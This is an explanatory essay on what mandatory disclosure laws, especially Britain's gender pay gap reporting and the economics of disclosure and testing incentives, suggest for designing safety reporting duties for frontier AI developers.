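# What mandatory disclosure laws reveal about designing AI safety reporting requirements

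## How mandatory disclosure is supposed to change behaviour

Mandatory disclosure is a legal duty to report information about oneself, to the public or to a regulator, without a duty to change the thing reported. Such laws require listed companies to publish their accounts, factories to publish their releases of toxic chemicals, and employers in several countries to publish the gap between men's and women's pay. The United States required accurate labelling of food ingredients in 1906 and financial statements from companies selling shares in 1933, but according to *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), disclosure became a mainstream tool of regulation in the mid-1980s.

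A pure disclosure law requires a firm to report information without setting a standard for its conduct or making it liable for harm. British employers with 250 or more staff, for instance, must report their pay gap every year, but no law tells them what the gap should be. Government guidance, *Gender pay gap reporting and creating an action plan* (2026), treats even a plan for narrowing it as voluntary, though plans are due to become compulsory from spring 2027 if legislation passes. Lawmakers can instead set a standard, such as a limit on emissions, and punish firms that miss it, or they can rely on liability, which leaves firms to their own judgement but lets the people they injure sue for compensation. According to Fung and colleagues, standards and taxes both give firms a clear signal, but a standard dictates the response while a tax leaves it to the firm. Disclosure also leaves the response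 to the firm, but its signal is ambiguous because it depends on how other people interpret the information. Weil, Graham and Fung write in *Targeting Transparency* that governments turn to disclosure when rules, taxes and subsidies prove impractical.

A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains AI models above a computing threshold set in law, knows far more than any government about how it tested its models, what the results were and how it uses unreleased models internally. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry and described the science of evaluating AI as immature. That makes it hard to write a fixed safety standard. The laws that California, New York and Illinois have since adopted rely mainly on developers reporting serious incidents and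 how they manage catastrophic risks. These laws are too new to show whether reporting changes developers' behaviour, but older disclosure laws have been in force long enough to succeed or fail.

### From report to response

The standard account of how disclosure works comes from Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who examined eighteen policies in *Full Disclosure* (2009). In their account, a firm measures something and reports the result truthfully. Somebody reads the report, understands it and acts on it, perhaps by shopping elsewhere or calling a minister. The firm notices this response and changes what lawmakers originally cared about.

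Los Angeles County's restaurant grades, introduced in 1997, come close to the ideal for mandatory disclosure. An inspector scores the kitchen on a 100-point checklist, the restaurant posts an A, B or C in its window, and diners see the letter when they are choosing where to eat. Owners with a C lose customers, so they have a reason to clean up. The scheme also has an advantage over most disclosure laws because a government inspector does the measuring, whereas pay-gap laws and AI laws leave it to the firm.

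Measurement can fail even when no one has a motive to lie. Fung and colleagues describe this problem in American states that tried to make hospitals disclose medical errors. It can take a long investigation to tell an error from an unavoidable complication, and often few people are present when an error happens. A firm can also measure the wrong thing accurately. American factories reported their toxic releases in pounds, so a pound of a mild irritant counted the same as a pound of a carcinogen.

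Truthful reporting is the next step that can fail, through either misreporting or gaming. Misreporting means filing false figures, by error or on purpose. Gaming means improving the reported figure, or avoiding the report, without improving what the report is meant to measure. For example, some manufacturers cut their reported pollution by changing how they estimated it, while their actual pollution stayed the same. The usual remedy for misreporting is verification, a check by someone other than the reporting firm. Verification is less effective against gaming because a gamed figure may be accurate.

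Even when a report is honest, its readers may ignore it or misread it. Most patients ignore hospital report cards and ask their doctor or family instead. Journalists read the toxic-release figures, but many treated the pounds released as a measure of danger and wrote headlines about the "worst polluters", which encouraged managers to reduce the weight of their releases rather than the risk. Other readers understand the information but cannot act on it. Fung and colleagues found that workplace labels on hazardous substances had little effect, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to and little power to change the conditions they worked in.

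The firm then has to respond in the right direction. A carmaker with a three- or four-year design cycle cannot quickly fix a model that tends to roll over. Nutrition labels gave food companies mixed signals, because lawmakers wanted shoppers to avoid saturated fat but many shoppers were counting calories. Fung and colleagues therefore distinguish a law that has effects, meaning people visibly change their behaviour, from a law that is effective, meaning the change serves the law's purpose.

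Disclosure can often fail to change behaviour even when each step usually works. For example, if measuring, reporting, reading, acting and responding each worked 80% of the time, independently of one another, the whole chain would work only about a third of the time.

### Whether anyone reads the reports

The best-known sceptics of disclosure, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, build their case on much the same observation. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they argue that success takes "an impossibly long series of unlikely achievements" by lawmakers, firms and readers. Their main complaint is that people dislike making complicated decisions, make them with little information when they must, and skip the documents meant to help. Simplifying a form does not solve the problem, because the reader faces so many others. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014),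 Ben-Shahar gives the example of a mortgage form that an American regulator redesigned with great care and tested successfully in the laboratory. Borrowers at a real closing receive it in a stack of at least 50 forms. He calls this the accumulation problem, because each new disclosure law uses some of readers' limited attention and leaves less for the rest. He and Schneider would abandon mandatory disclosure without waiting for a replacement.

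Disclosure can change behaviour even if ordinary people never read it, because regulators, journalists, investors and rival firms can read it on their behalf. A 1975 law, which Congress strengthened in 1989, requires American banks to disclose their mortgage lending by race, sex, income and neighbourhood. Few borrowers are likely to have studied the tables, but campaign groups used them to negotiate with particular banks, and regulators considered them when a bank asked permission to merge. Analysts similarly interpret company accounts for investors. The legal scholar Eric Orts argues in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that a published figure also gives private litigants and public enforcers something to hold a company to.

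Ben-Shahar and Schneider anticipated this argument and were not persuaded. They wrote that expert readers are not typical customers, and that a firm can often identify them and give them a better deal without extending it to anyone else. Consumer watchdogs can get the information they need without a mandate, often by testing the product themselves.

The sceptics' argument holds for toasters, which a watchdog can buy and test, but it is much weaker where the information exists only inside the firm. No watchdog can buy and test a company's payroll, and outsiders cannot compel a firm to hand over records it wants to withhold. The sceptics' evidence also comes mostly from documents given to individuals who are about to borrow money, have an operation or sign a contract. A pay-gap report or an AI developer's safety report has a different audience, and a small number of attentive readers may be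 enough. The accumulation of disclosures is still a problem, however, because a newspaper faced with ten thousand filings will read the ones from famous companies.

In *TMI?*, a review of the sceptics' book, Bubb (2015) objects to a presumption against disclosure, but he also doubts the more favourable verdict of Fung, Graham and Weil, who judged six of the eight policies they examined most closely to be at least moderately effective. Restaurant grades appeared to improve health in Los Angeles but not in San Diego, where nearly every restaurant got an A, and Bubb thinks the useful question is what Los Angeles did differently.

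### Three routes of influence

A reporting duty can change a firm's behaviour when someone reads the report and pressures the firm to respond. It can also work in other ways, which call for different laws.

The familiar way for disclosure to change behaviour is through outside pressure from customers, investors, campaigners, journalists and officials, who see a firm's figure and punish the firm for a bad one. Pressure can have an effect even if it never arrives. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before their first figures came out. In *Disclosure*, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) report a related pattern, in which firms often change their products even when customers barely react to the disclosure. They call this the "telltale heart effect", after the Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his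 victim's heart. One study they review found that fast-food chains in areas that required calorie counts on menus added more healthy main dishes than chains in areas that did not, though the average calorie content of main dishes did not change differently in the two groups. Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that managers overestimate how closely the public is watching, in which case the effect may fade once managers find out.

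Pressure from staff works differently because employees can compare a report with what they see every day, and they can complain, bargain or leave. But they often lack the time or training to interpret the report. American rules on hazardous chemicals at work seem to have influenced employers more than workers, and to have had more effect where a union could interpret the information. A law that relies on pressure from staff can require employers to give the report only to employees instead of publishing it.

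The last way disclosure can change a firm's behaviour works even if nobody outside the firm reads the report. A firm must produce a number before it can report it, and its managers may not have known that number. Some American banks discovered from their mortgage disclosures that they had been neglecting good customers in inner-city neighbourhoods. Fung and colleagues note that safety and environmental officers may also use a reporting duty to win support for changes they had long urged without success. Firms could learn in this way even if the law kept their reports confidential, but the effect is likely to be small when a firm already knows the figure and is content with it.

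### Pay gaps and unequal pay

Laws on pay reporting offer some of the best evidence on disclosure, but the figure they produce, the gender pay gap, is easy to misread. It is the difference between men's and women's average or median pay, as a share of men's. The median is the pay of the person in the middle when everyone is ranked by pay. According to the Office for National Statistics, median hourly earnings for British employees in April 2025 were £20.27 for men and £18.87 for women. The £1.40 difference is 6.9 percent of the men's figure.

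The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Gender pay gap reporting* (2022) distinguishes a gender pay gap, which compares the pay of all men and all women in a firm, from unequal pay, which means paying a woman less than a man for the same or similar work and is unlawful in Britain. A firm can pay men and women the same for every job and still have a large gap. Suppose a firm has 100 men and 100 women, and pays senior staff £30 an hour and junior staff £15. Sixty of the men are senior, but only forty of the women are. Men then average £24 and women £21, a gap of 12.5 percent. The median man is senior and the median woman is junior, so the median gap is 50 percent.

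The firm can game this measure by moving thirty of the junior women's jobs to a contractor. The median woman still on the payroll is then senior, and the median pay gap drops to zero without anyone getting a pay rise.

Real figures can change sharply for similar reasons. The median gender pay gap at Ireland's Central Bank rose from 0.8 percent in 2024 to 13.9 percent in 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Gender pay gap widens at Central Bank to 13.9 per cent* (2026). The bank attributed the increase to the spread of men and women across grades and denied any inequality within roles. Neither figure alone shows whether the bank discriminated.

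### How to tell whether a law worked

If pay gaps shrink after a reporting law takes effect, the law may be the cause, or the gaps may have been shrinking anyway. Economists can often separate the two because most pay-reporting laws exempt firms with fewer than a set number of employees. This creates a natural experiment, in which the law treats similar firms differently and researchers can estimate its effect by comparing them.

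The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in firms a law covers with the change in similar firms it does not cover. With invented numbers:

| Average gender pay gap | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that must report | 18% | 15% | −3 points |
| Firms below the threshold | 18% | 17% | −1 point |

The reporting firms' figure fell by three percentage points, but the figure for firms below the threshold, which had no duty to report, also fell by one point. The estimated effect of the law is therefore a fall of two percentage points. Looking only at the reporting firms would have overstated the effect by half.

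The subtraction assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the law, the gap in the reporting firms would have changed by as much as it did in the others. This can't be observed directly, so researchers check whether the two groups were moving together in earlier years, and they often compare only firms just above and just below the threshold. If the gap in larger firms was going to fall by two points anyway, say because they had begun promoting more women, the true effect in the example is one point. The estimate can also be too low if smaller firms copy their larger rivals, because the law then narrows the gap in the comparison group as well.

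Firms below the threshold file no reports, so researchers need pay data collected for some other purpose, such as tax records or official surveys. Using these data also prevents a firm from distorting the estimate by filing a false report. A two-point fall in the pay gap could mean that women's pay rose or that men's grew more slowly, so researchers have to estimate each separately to find out.

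## What economic theory predicts when firms must disclose

A natural experiment can estimate a reporting law's effect, but the estimate is hard to interpret without some idea of what to expect. Economists have modelled why firms stay silent, where they put their effort once somebody measures it, how they bargain when staff can compare pay, and whether they look for problems they would have to report. Each model's assumptions fit some reporting laws better than others.

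### Why firms might disclose without a law

In theory, firms may disclose everything even without a legal duty. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. The seller cannot lie but may say nothing, or something vague such as "at least three". If buyers hear nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have earned more by saying so. If they hear "at least six", they should conclude that there are exactly six. The seller therefore gains nothing by being vague and discloses the true number.

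Economists use the term unravelling for a process in which disclosure by some firms gives others a reason to disclose. Suppose five firms have pay gaps of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent, and job applicants prefer a small gap. If all five keep quiet, applicants assume each has the average gap, 20 percent, so the firms at 0 and 10 do better by publishing. The three silent firms now average 30 percent, so the firm at 20 publishes too. The remaining two average 35 percent, so the firm at 30 publishes, and applicants can work out that the last firm has a gap of 40.

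Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News*, using a model where a salesperson chooses which facts to show a buyer. The buyer assumes that any missing fact is unfavourable, so the salesperson's best response is to show everything.

If unravelling always worked, a duty to disclose would add nothing to a ban on lying. Grossman drew this conclusion for cases where disclosure is free. He also thought a broad duty could do harm, because a seller who fears a lawsuit over an omission may disclose so much that buyers cannot find the facts that matter. But he urged "extreme caution" about applying his conclusion to policy, since it fails when disclosure is costly.

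It can also fail when buyers cannot check what the seller tells them. In Grossman's example, a doctor can prove which medical school he attended but not that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Milgrom's buyer must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", which few outsiders could do for a company's internal safety tests. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts, and found that the salesperson then reports the most favourable ones. This gives some support to the sceptics' worry about the accumulation of disclosures.

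Unravelling also needs a firm that knows what its audience wants and an audience that is suspicious enough of silence. When a firm is unsure of its audience's preferences, keeping quiet can be the safer choice (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Silence is Safest*, 2018). Laboratory and field evidence suggests that buyers often fail to treat silence as bad news, especially in complicated markets.

The assumption that matters most for safety reporting is that every firm knows the facts about itself. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) drop this assumption in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, and unravelling stops partway. This happens in the earlier example if we add five firms that have never calculated their pay gaps. Their gaps also average 20 percent, and they cannot prove that they don't know them. The firms at 30 and 40 can stay silent and be mistaken for these firms. The seven silent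 firms average about 24 percent, so the firm at 20 still publishes, but the firm at 30 does better by staying silent.

A mandate is useful here because it exposes the firms at 30 and 40. The theory therefore predicts that a disclosure law will reveal little where silence already counts against a firm. Where unravelling has stalled, the figures the law forces firms to publish should be worse on average than those firms had volunteered. Lobbying offers a rough test of whether silence already counted against firms. The National Restaurant Association, which represents the whole industry, strongly opposed Los Angeles County's hygiene grade cards. If diners had already assumed the worst about restaurants that kept their scores private, only the dirtiest restaurants would have had a reason to resist a posting rule.

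### Effort moves to what the report measures

A firm that has to publish a figure has a reason to improve it, and may do so by neglecting something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied this problem in employment contracts in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. The worker has limited time and attention, so extra effort on one task usually makes effort on the others harder. For a fixed wage, the worker will do a reasonable amount of work and divide it among the tasks as the employer asks.

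Their leading example is a bonus for teachers whose pupils score well in tests. Supporters expect the bonus to make teachers work harder. Opponents expect teachers to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested. In the model, the opponents can be right even if the test measures basic skills perfectly. The same reasoning applies to a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily see whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the builder paid attention to detail. If the unmeasured work is essential to the job, a bonus for speed draws all of the builder's effort away from it, and the owner does best to pay a fixed amount.

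The size of the right bonus depends on how much other work it displaces. When the measure is reliable, the formula in the model comes down to

reward = *b*₁ − *k* × *b*₂

where *b*₁ is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, *b*₂ is the value of an hour on the unmeasured task, and *k* is the number of unmeasured hours the worker drops for each extra measured hour. Suppose *b*₁ is 5 and *b*₂ is 8. If each extra hour on the measured task displaces half an hour of the other, the best reward is 5 − 4 = 1, far below the 5 that the measured work seems to be worth. If it displaces a full hour, the reward is −3, and the employer should discourage the measured task. But the tasks may also help each other. If an extra hour on the measured task leads the worker to do half an hour more of the other, *k* is −0.5 and the best reward rises to 9.

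Good publicity and the fear of bad publicity act as a reward for whatever the law makes a firm publish, even though nobody pays the firm by formula for its figures. The model therefore predicts that the reported figure will improve and that unreported work competing for the same staff and money will suffer. For example, if an AI developer's safety researchers spend weeks drafting documents, they have less time for testing. But unreported work should improve if it shares a cause with the reported figure. An employer that reviews its promotions to narrow its gender pay gap may find that it has also been overlooking good candidates from ethnic minorities.

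This shift of effort differs from gaming because the measured outcome really does improve. A teacher who drills basic skills produces pupils with better basic skills. Gaming is closer to what a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, did in 1989, when she gave her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to raise her own performance rating. Verification might expose the Greenville teacher, but it would not reveal a problem with the drilling, and neither would a study of the reported figure alone. Researchers testing the prediction therefore need data on something the law doesn't cover.

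A lawmaker who expects this problem can require firms to report on the neglected work too, if anyone can measure it, or put less pressure on firms to improve the figure they already publish. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that strong incentives for the measured tasks do not draw effort away from the others. A firm could apply this by assigning one group of staff to compile its reports and another to look for hazards.

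### When staff can compare pay

Pay reporting has a further complication, because the people who read the information may be bargaining with the firm. Cullen and Pakzad‐Hurson (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, model a firm that knows how much a job is worth to it and workers who do not. The firm sets a maximum wage in advance. Each worker then bargains alone by proposing a wage, which the firm accepts or rejects. Transparency in the model is how quickly workers learn what their colleagues earn, and through that, the firm's maximum.

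In a simple example, ten workers each produce £30 an hour for a firm. Nine of them earn £20, and the tenth threatens to leave unless she gets £25. If pay is secret, the firm agrees, because it still makes £5 an hour from her work and would make nothing if she left. If pay is open, the other nine will ask for £25 too, which would cost the firm £45 an hour, so it refuses the raise and risks losing her. Workers who expect a refusal ask for less. Open pay therefore reduces pay differences between workers but also lowers their average pay.

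Cullen and Pakzad-Hurson tested the model on laws that thirteen American states introduced between 2004 and 2016 to stop employers from punishing staff who discussed their pay. *Equilibrium Effects of Pay Transparency*, their summary in Microeconomic Insights, reports a difference-in-differences comparison in which the average wages of full-time workers fell by about 2 percent over three years. Wages fell by about 4 percent for college-educated workers, who tend to negotiate for themselves, and by a negligible amount in unionised occupations, where one agreement already covers everyone. This pattern makes the bargaining explanation more convincing, because there is no obvious reason why a general slowdown in wages would have left unionised jobs unaffected.

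The model covers only what workers learn about pay inside their own firm. The two economists warn that information about pay at other firms may have the opposite effect, since it can direct workers to better-paying employers or make firms compete harder for staff. Public pay-gap reports don't fit either case exactly. They let people compare firms, but they contain averages, and a worker cannot demand a raise to match an average. The bargaining effect should therefore be weaker than under laws that let staff learn each other's wages.

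The model predicts that pay-gap disclosure laws may narrow a gap by reducing raises for better-paid employees, without any woman earning more. Men's raises shrank in this way in Britain. The effect should be largest where employees negotiate individually and smallest where unions negotiate for them.

### Why a firm might stop looking for problems

An employer can calculate its pay gap from its own payroll at little cost, but a chemical company may need years of studies to learn that a product is harmful, and an AI developer may need months of testing to learn what a model can do. A law that requires firms to publish what they know about such hazards gives them a reason not to investigate.

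Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test costs a firm 1 and has a 20 percent chance of finding a hazard. Knowing about the hazard saves the firm 10, because it can fix the product before an accident. Disclosing the hazard costs the firm 8 in lost sales and reputation.

| | No duty to disclose | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving from finding the hazard | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 |
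| Expected cost of publishing it | 0 | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 |
| Cost of the test | 1 | 1 |
| Value of testing to the firm | 1 | −0.6 |

If the firm has no duty to disclose, it runs the test and quietly fixes any hazard it finds. The duty makes testing lose the firm 0.6 on average, so the firm stops testing. The public gets no report, and a hazard that the firm would have fixed stays in the product.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1984), in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, examined a firm's choices when testing costs nothing. Polinsky and Shavell let the cost vary from firm to firm and add customers who draw sensible conclusions from what firms disclose or leave out. In their model, a voluntary rule encourages testing in two ways. A firm can keep bad results to itself, and a firm that never tests suffers because customers suspect it of hiding them. A mandatory rule removes both incentives.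 Firms must disclose bad results, and customers know that a silent firm has no results to disclose, so they treat its product as average.

Mandatory disclosure still has a clear advantage, because customers learn about every hazard that firms do find. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society overall, and they found no simple condition that determines which. They also show why firms may test too little under a mandate: a firm captures only part of what its customers gain from better information. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the firm's benefit from testing under a mandatory rule is exactly half the benefit to society.

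The case against mandates is weaker in earlier work. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that can raise a good's value from information that only reveals its value in advance. He concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much incentive to investigate, and that sellers should have to disclose what they learn, though buyers may sometimes need the freedom to stay silent. A later paper, *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, shows that this conclusion depends on buyer and seller starting out equally informed. If owners know more than buyers about their assets before they investigate, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the ideal result, and a voluntary rule may do better. Firms that build complicated products usually know more about them than their customers, so the later paper seems the better guide to safety reporting.

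The worked example also leaves out any gain from publishing a clean result. If that gain exceeds 0.75, testing is worthwhile even with the disclosure duty, because an 80 percent chance of the gain is worth more than the missing 0.6. Testing would also be worthwhile if a bad reputation for skipping it cost the firm more than 0.6. Polinsky and Shavell note that when firms have some idea of their own risks beforehand, customers will read a decision not to test as a bad sign. But customers can do this only if they know which firms tested, which is a reason to make firms report the tests they ran as well as the results.

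Liability can also restore the incentive. If a firm must pay for all the harm its product causes, whether or not it was careless, Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules lead to the same result, as long as customers cannot reduce the harm themselves. The firm wants to know about hazards because it will pay for them, and customers expect full compensation. Liability would not work this way for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

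The theory predicts that a duty to disclose known hazards will reduce voluntary testing, especially where publication is costly and a clean result earns little. A fall in reported hazards after such a law could therefore mean that firms made their products safer or that they stopped looking. To tell which, researchers need separate data on how much testing firms do or how much harm occurs. Some proposals for AI reporting already rely on this argument.

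A lawmaker can respond by requiring the test itself. In the example, a penalty above 0.6 for skipping it makes testing the cheaper choice, or above 1.2 if inspectors catch only half of the firms that skip it. Pay-gap laws work this way. They require a particular figure, so an employer cannot claim not to know it. But the regulator must know which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for anyone heavier, and mattress makers to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes but not the toxicity of the smoke. A firm that passes the required test still has no reason to investigate further if it would have to publish what it found. Letting firms choose the test is unlikely to help. *Test Design* finds that simple pass/fail tests tend to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a social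 planner could do better by raising the standard for a pass.

The alternative is to make disclosure cheaper for the firm. In the example, a firm gains from testing if disclosure costs less than 5, the break-even point, since 0.2 × (10 − 5) − 1 = 0. If firms reported hazards in confidence to a regulator and this cost them only 3, the test would be worth 0.4 and they would run it without the threat of a penalty. Both remedies assume that the state can find out what a firm did or what it knows. Polinsky and Shavell think this is plausible because governments can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath.

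Confidential reporting removes the outside pressure that disclosure laws usually rely on, and customers cannot avoid a hazard they have not heard of. The firm also has less reason to prevent hazards, because the fear of public embarrassment that discourages testing also encourages firms to build safer products. Confidential reporting therefore works only if the regulator reads the reports and has the power to act on them.

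## Britain's public pay-gap reports

Britain's pay-gap law relies on publicity. Since 2018 anyone has been able to look up a large employer's gender pay gap online. Economists have used the 250-employee threshold to estimate the law's effect on pay.

### What employers must publish

*The Equality Act 2010 (Gender Pay Gap Information) Regulations 2017* cover private and voluntary employers in England, Scotland and Wales that have at least 250 employees on 5 April, the "snapshot date". Separate regulations cover public bodies, whose snapshot date is 31 March. Companies in the same group count their staff and report separately. An employer has a year from the snapshot date to publish:

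- the gap between men's and women's mean hourly pay
- the gap between their median hourly pay
- the gap between their mean bonuses
- the gap between their median bonuses
- the share of men and the share of women who received a bonus
- the shares of men and women in each quarter of the workforce, ranked by pay

The four gaps are percentages of men's pay or bonuses. Part-time staff count the same as full-time staff. The hourly figures leave out overtime pay and anyone on reduced pay because of leave.

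Employers must post the figures on their own websites for at least three years and on a searchable government site. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the law, can take action against an employer that fails to publish but not one whose gap stays wide. About 10,500 employers have to report each year. They account for 0.4 percent of British firms but 40 percent of employment.

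Before the law, very few employers published these figures voluntarily. *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (Blundell, Duchini and colleagues, 2024) cites a pre-law government survey of 855 firms with at least 150 staff. Only a third had ever calculated their gap, and 3 percent had made it public. Because so many firms didn't know their own gap, a firm's failure to publish revealed little about it. Even now, fewer than 600 firms below the size threshold publish each year, less than 0.1 percent of such firms.

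When the government suspended enforcement in 2020 because of the pandemic, the share of covered employers that reported fell from 99.8 percent to 64 percent, according to the Government Equalities Office's *Post-implementation review of the Equality Act 2010 (Gender Pay Gap Information) Regulations* (2023). The law has clearly produced information that most employers would not have volunteered. Ministers also expected it to prompt employers to narrow their gaps, but whether it has done so is harder to establish.

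### Pay on either side of 250 employees

The most thorough test comes from Blundell and colleagues, who studied people working in firms with 200 to 300 staff between 2013 and 2021. Their data come from an official survey that follows 1 percent of the workforce and that employers must answer by law.

In the study, a firm counted as covered if it had at least 250 staff in 2015, before the government announced the threshold. Otherwise, a firm that shrank to avoid reporting would have moved into the comparison group and distorted it. But about three in ten firms later crossed the threshold, so some in the covered group had no duty to report and some in the comparison group did. This probably makes the estimated effect too small.

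The study uses a triple-difference design, which adds one more subtraction to difference-in-differences. It estimates how men's pay changed in covered firms relative to smaller ones, does the same for women, and compares the two results. This removes the effect of anything that changed men's and women's pay equally, such as a bad year for firms just above the threshold.

| Effect of the law on hourly pay | |
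|---|---|
| Men in covered firms | −2.9% |
| Women in covered firms | +0.1% |
| Women's pay relative to men's | +3.0 points |

Before the law, men in the covered firms earned an average of £15.94 an hour and women £13.36, a gap of about £2.60, or 16 percent of men's pay. A narrowing of three percentage points is therefore a 19 percent cut in the gap, or about 50 pence an hour. Almost all of the narrowing came from changes in men's pay, and the tiny rise in women's pay could easily be chance.

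Men's pay grew more slowly in covered firms than elsewhere, but pay cuts were no more common there. The timing also fits the law, since pay in the two groups of firms had moved together until 2017. Men's pay in covered firms was 0.7 percent behind in April 2018, when the first reports were due, and 3.6 percent behind a year later. The shortfall shrank to 2.3 percent in April 2020, just after the government suspended reporting. Blundell and colleagues take this as a sign that the law had been disciplining employers. However, the sample was a quarter smaller that year, and a change this small is well within the margin of error.

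The study attributes the slowdown to smaller bonuses and fewer promotions for men. Bonuses and other extra payments stayed constant as a share of basic pay, so they fell behind in pounds along with it. The evidence on promotions is weaker. The survey does not record them consistently, so the study counts any rise of at least 30 percent in hourly pay within the same firm as a promotion. Men's chances of promotion fell in 2019 but did not change significantly over the whole period. Basic pay alone grew 2.8 percent less, so most of the effect must have come through ordinary wages, including the pay men missed by not being promoted.

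### How solid the estimate is

Something else might have held back men's pay in larger firms around 2018. To check, Blundell and colleagues ran placebo tests, pretending that the threshold was 50 employees, then 100, and so on up to 450. A general trend affecting larger firms should have produced an apparent effect at some of these false thresholds, but none showed a significant change in the gap. Men's pay did slow by 1.1 percent at the false threshold of 100, but with eight false thresholds there is roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one such result by luck.

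They also varied the bandwidth, which is how far from 250 employees a firm could be and still be included. With a narrow bandwidth, the firms are very similar but have fewer workers in total, so the estimate is noisier.

| Size of firms compared | Men's pay | Women's pay | Narrowing of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 to 280 staff | −2.7% | +1.9% | 4.6 points |
| 200 to 300 staff | −2.9% | +0.1% | 3.0 points |
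| 180 to 320 staff | −2.6% | −0.7% | 1.9 points |
| 150 to 350 staff | −1.8% | −1.1% | 0.7 points |

The slowdown in men's pay is statistically significant in every row. The narrowing of the gap depends much more on the band, because the estimate for women varies from a small gain to a small loss. In the widest band, the narrowing is not statistically significant. It is also not significant when firms are classified by their size in 2014 instead of 2015, though men's pay still slows.

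Even in the preferred band, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way, so although the estimated cut is 19 percent of the original gap, the true cut could be anywhere from 3 percent to a third. The evidence that the law restrained men's pay is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular size of reduction in the gap.

### Whether publicity was responsible

Blundell and colleagues suspect that employers responded because the public could see their figures. In 2018 and 2019 the polling company YouGov ranked 1,342 brands by women's impressions of them and by whether workers would be proud or embarrassed to work for them. Firms with a published gap 13 points higher tended to rank nine places lower with women and ten places lower with workers, a small drop for a large difference in the gap. The rankings began only in 2018, so nobody can check whether these firms' reputations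 were changing before they had to publish.

Companies that advertise heavily should also be more sensitive to bad publicity. The pay gap narrowed by about 34 percent among firms that spent an above-average share of their sales on advertising before the law, and did not narrow among the rest. But both estimates are so imprecise that the difference between them could be chance, and advertising is only a rough measure of public exposure. For these reasons, the study calls its evidence on scrutiny suggestive. If embarrassment were the main reason employers narrowed their gaps, those with the widest gaps should also have improved most, but the published figures offer no strong evidence that they did.

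Shoppers may have reacted too. *Do Consumers Care About Gender Pay Gap Disclosure?* (Gibbons, Schmid Gibbons and Pursiainen, 2024) used mobile-phone locations to count visits to the American outlets of 133 firms covered by the British law. After the firms disclosed their gaps, visits rose by about 1 percent relative to nearby competitors, but firms with the largest gaps lost customers. Firms with unusually low traffic later reported smaller gaps.

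Few American shoppers are likely to know about British pay filings. The covered firms are also multinationals, which may have been gaining on local rivals for other reasons, and the phone data begin only three months before the first reporting deadline. But the result deserves some weight, because a general advantage for big chains would not easily explain why customers avoided the firms with the widest pay gaps.

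Employees seem to have reacted less than the public. *Employer gender pay gap publication in the United Kingdom* (2024), a review by the Australian government's Workplace Gender Equality Agency, cites a survey in which 81 percent of British employers reported little or no reaction from staff, and 2 percent reported a widespread one. Employers may not hear every complaint, but *The Impact of Mandated Pay Gap Transparency on Firms' Reputations as Employers* examined reviews on Glassdoor, a website where staff rate their employers, and also found little backlash against firms with large gaps. Reviews of firms that reported equal pay for men and women improved briefly.

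Reporting may also work by making managers look at their own figures. *The Ongoing Impact of Gender Pay Gap Transparency Legislation* (Jones, Kaya and Papps, 2022) tests this using the 2020 suspension. When the government announced the suspension on 24 March, days before the deadline, 2,934 employers had already reported for the year. Of the employers expected to report, 38 percent never did. By the 2021–22 reports, the average gap at employers that had reported before the announcement had fallen by 0.8 percentage points, or 6 percent, relative to those that skipped the year. The gaps in the two groups had followed similar paths before the suspension.

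Public interest in pay gaps was very low in the first weeks of the pandemic, so Jones and colleagues think the effect came mainly from managers and staff inside the organisations. The comparison is weakened because employers that skipped the report may have been the ones the pandemic hit hardest. The result held among employers in the same industry, which makes this less likely but cannot rule it out for individual firms. The effect was larger where women made up less of the workforce and where few workers belonged to unions. Perhaps employers with more women or stronger unions were already under pressure to think about pay.

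### Published gaps have barely moved

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Mandatory Gender Pay Gap Disclosure in the UK*, by the business-school professors Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal, instead compares the published gaps in employers' first and second reports. They found that gaps narrowed only in firms with 250 to 499 staff, and by just 0.41 percentage points. Among these firms, the narrowing was limited to those with relatively few women, which seem to have hired a few more into well-paid jobs. They concluded that the law had little effect on gaps after it came into force.

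Their study differs from the one by Blundell and colleagues in two ways that could explain much of the disagreement. Theirs has no comparison group of firms that didn't have to report, and it stops too early to capture most of the slowdown in men's pay. For private employers, the first report described pay in April 2017. The second described pay in April 2018, just as the first reports were due and before employers had seen how the public would respond.

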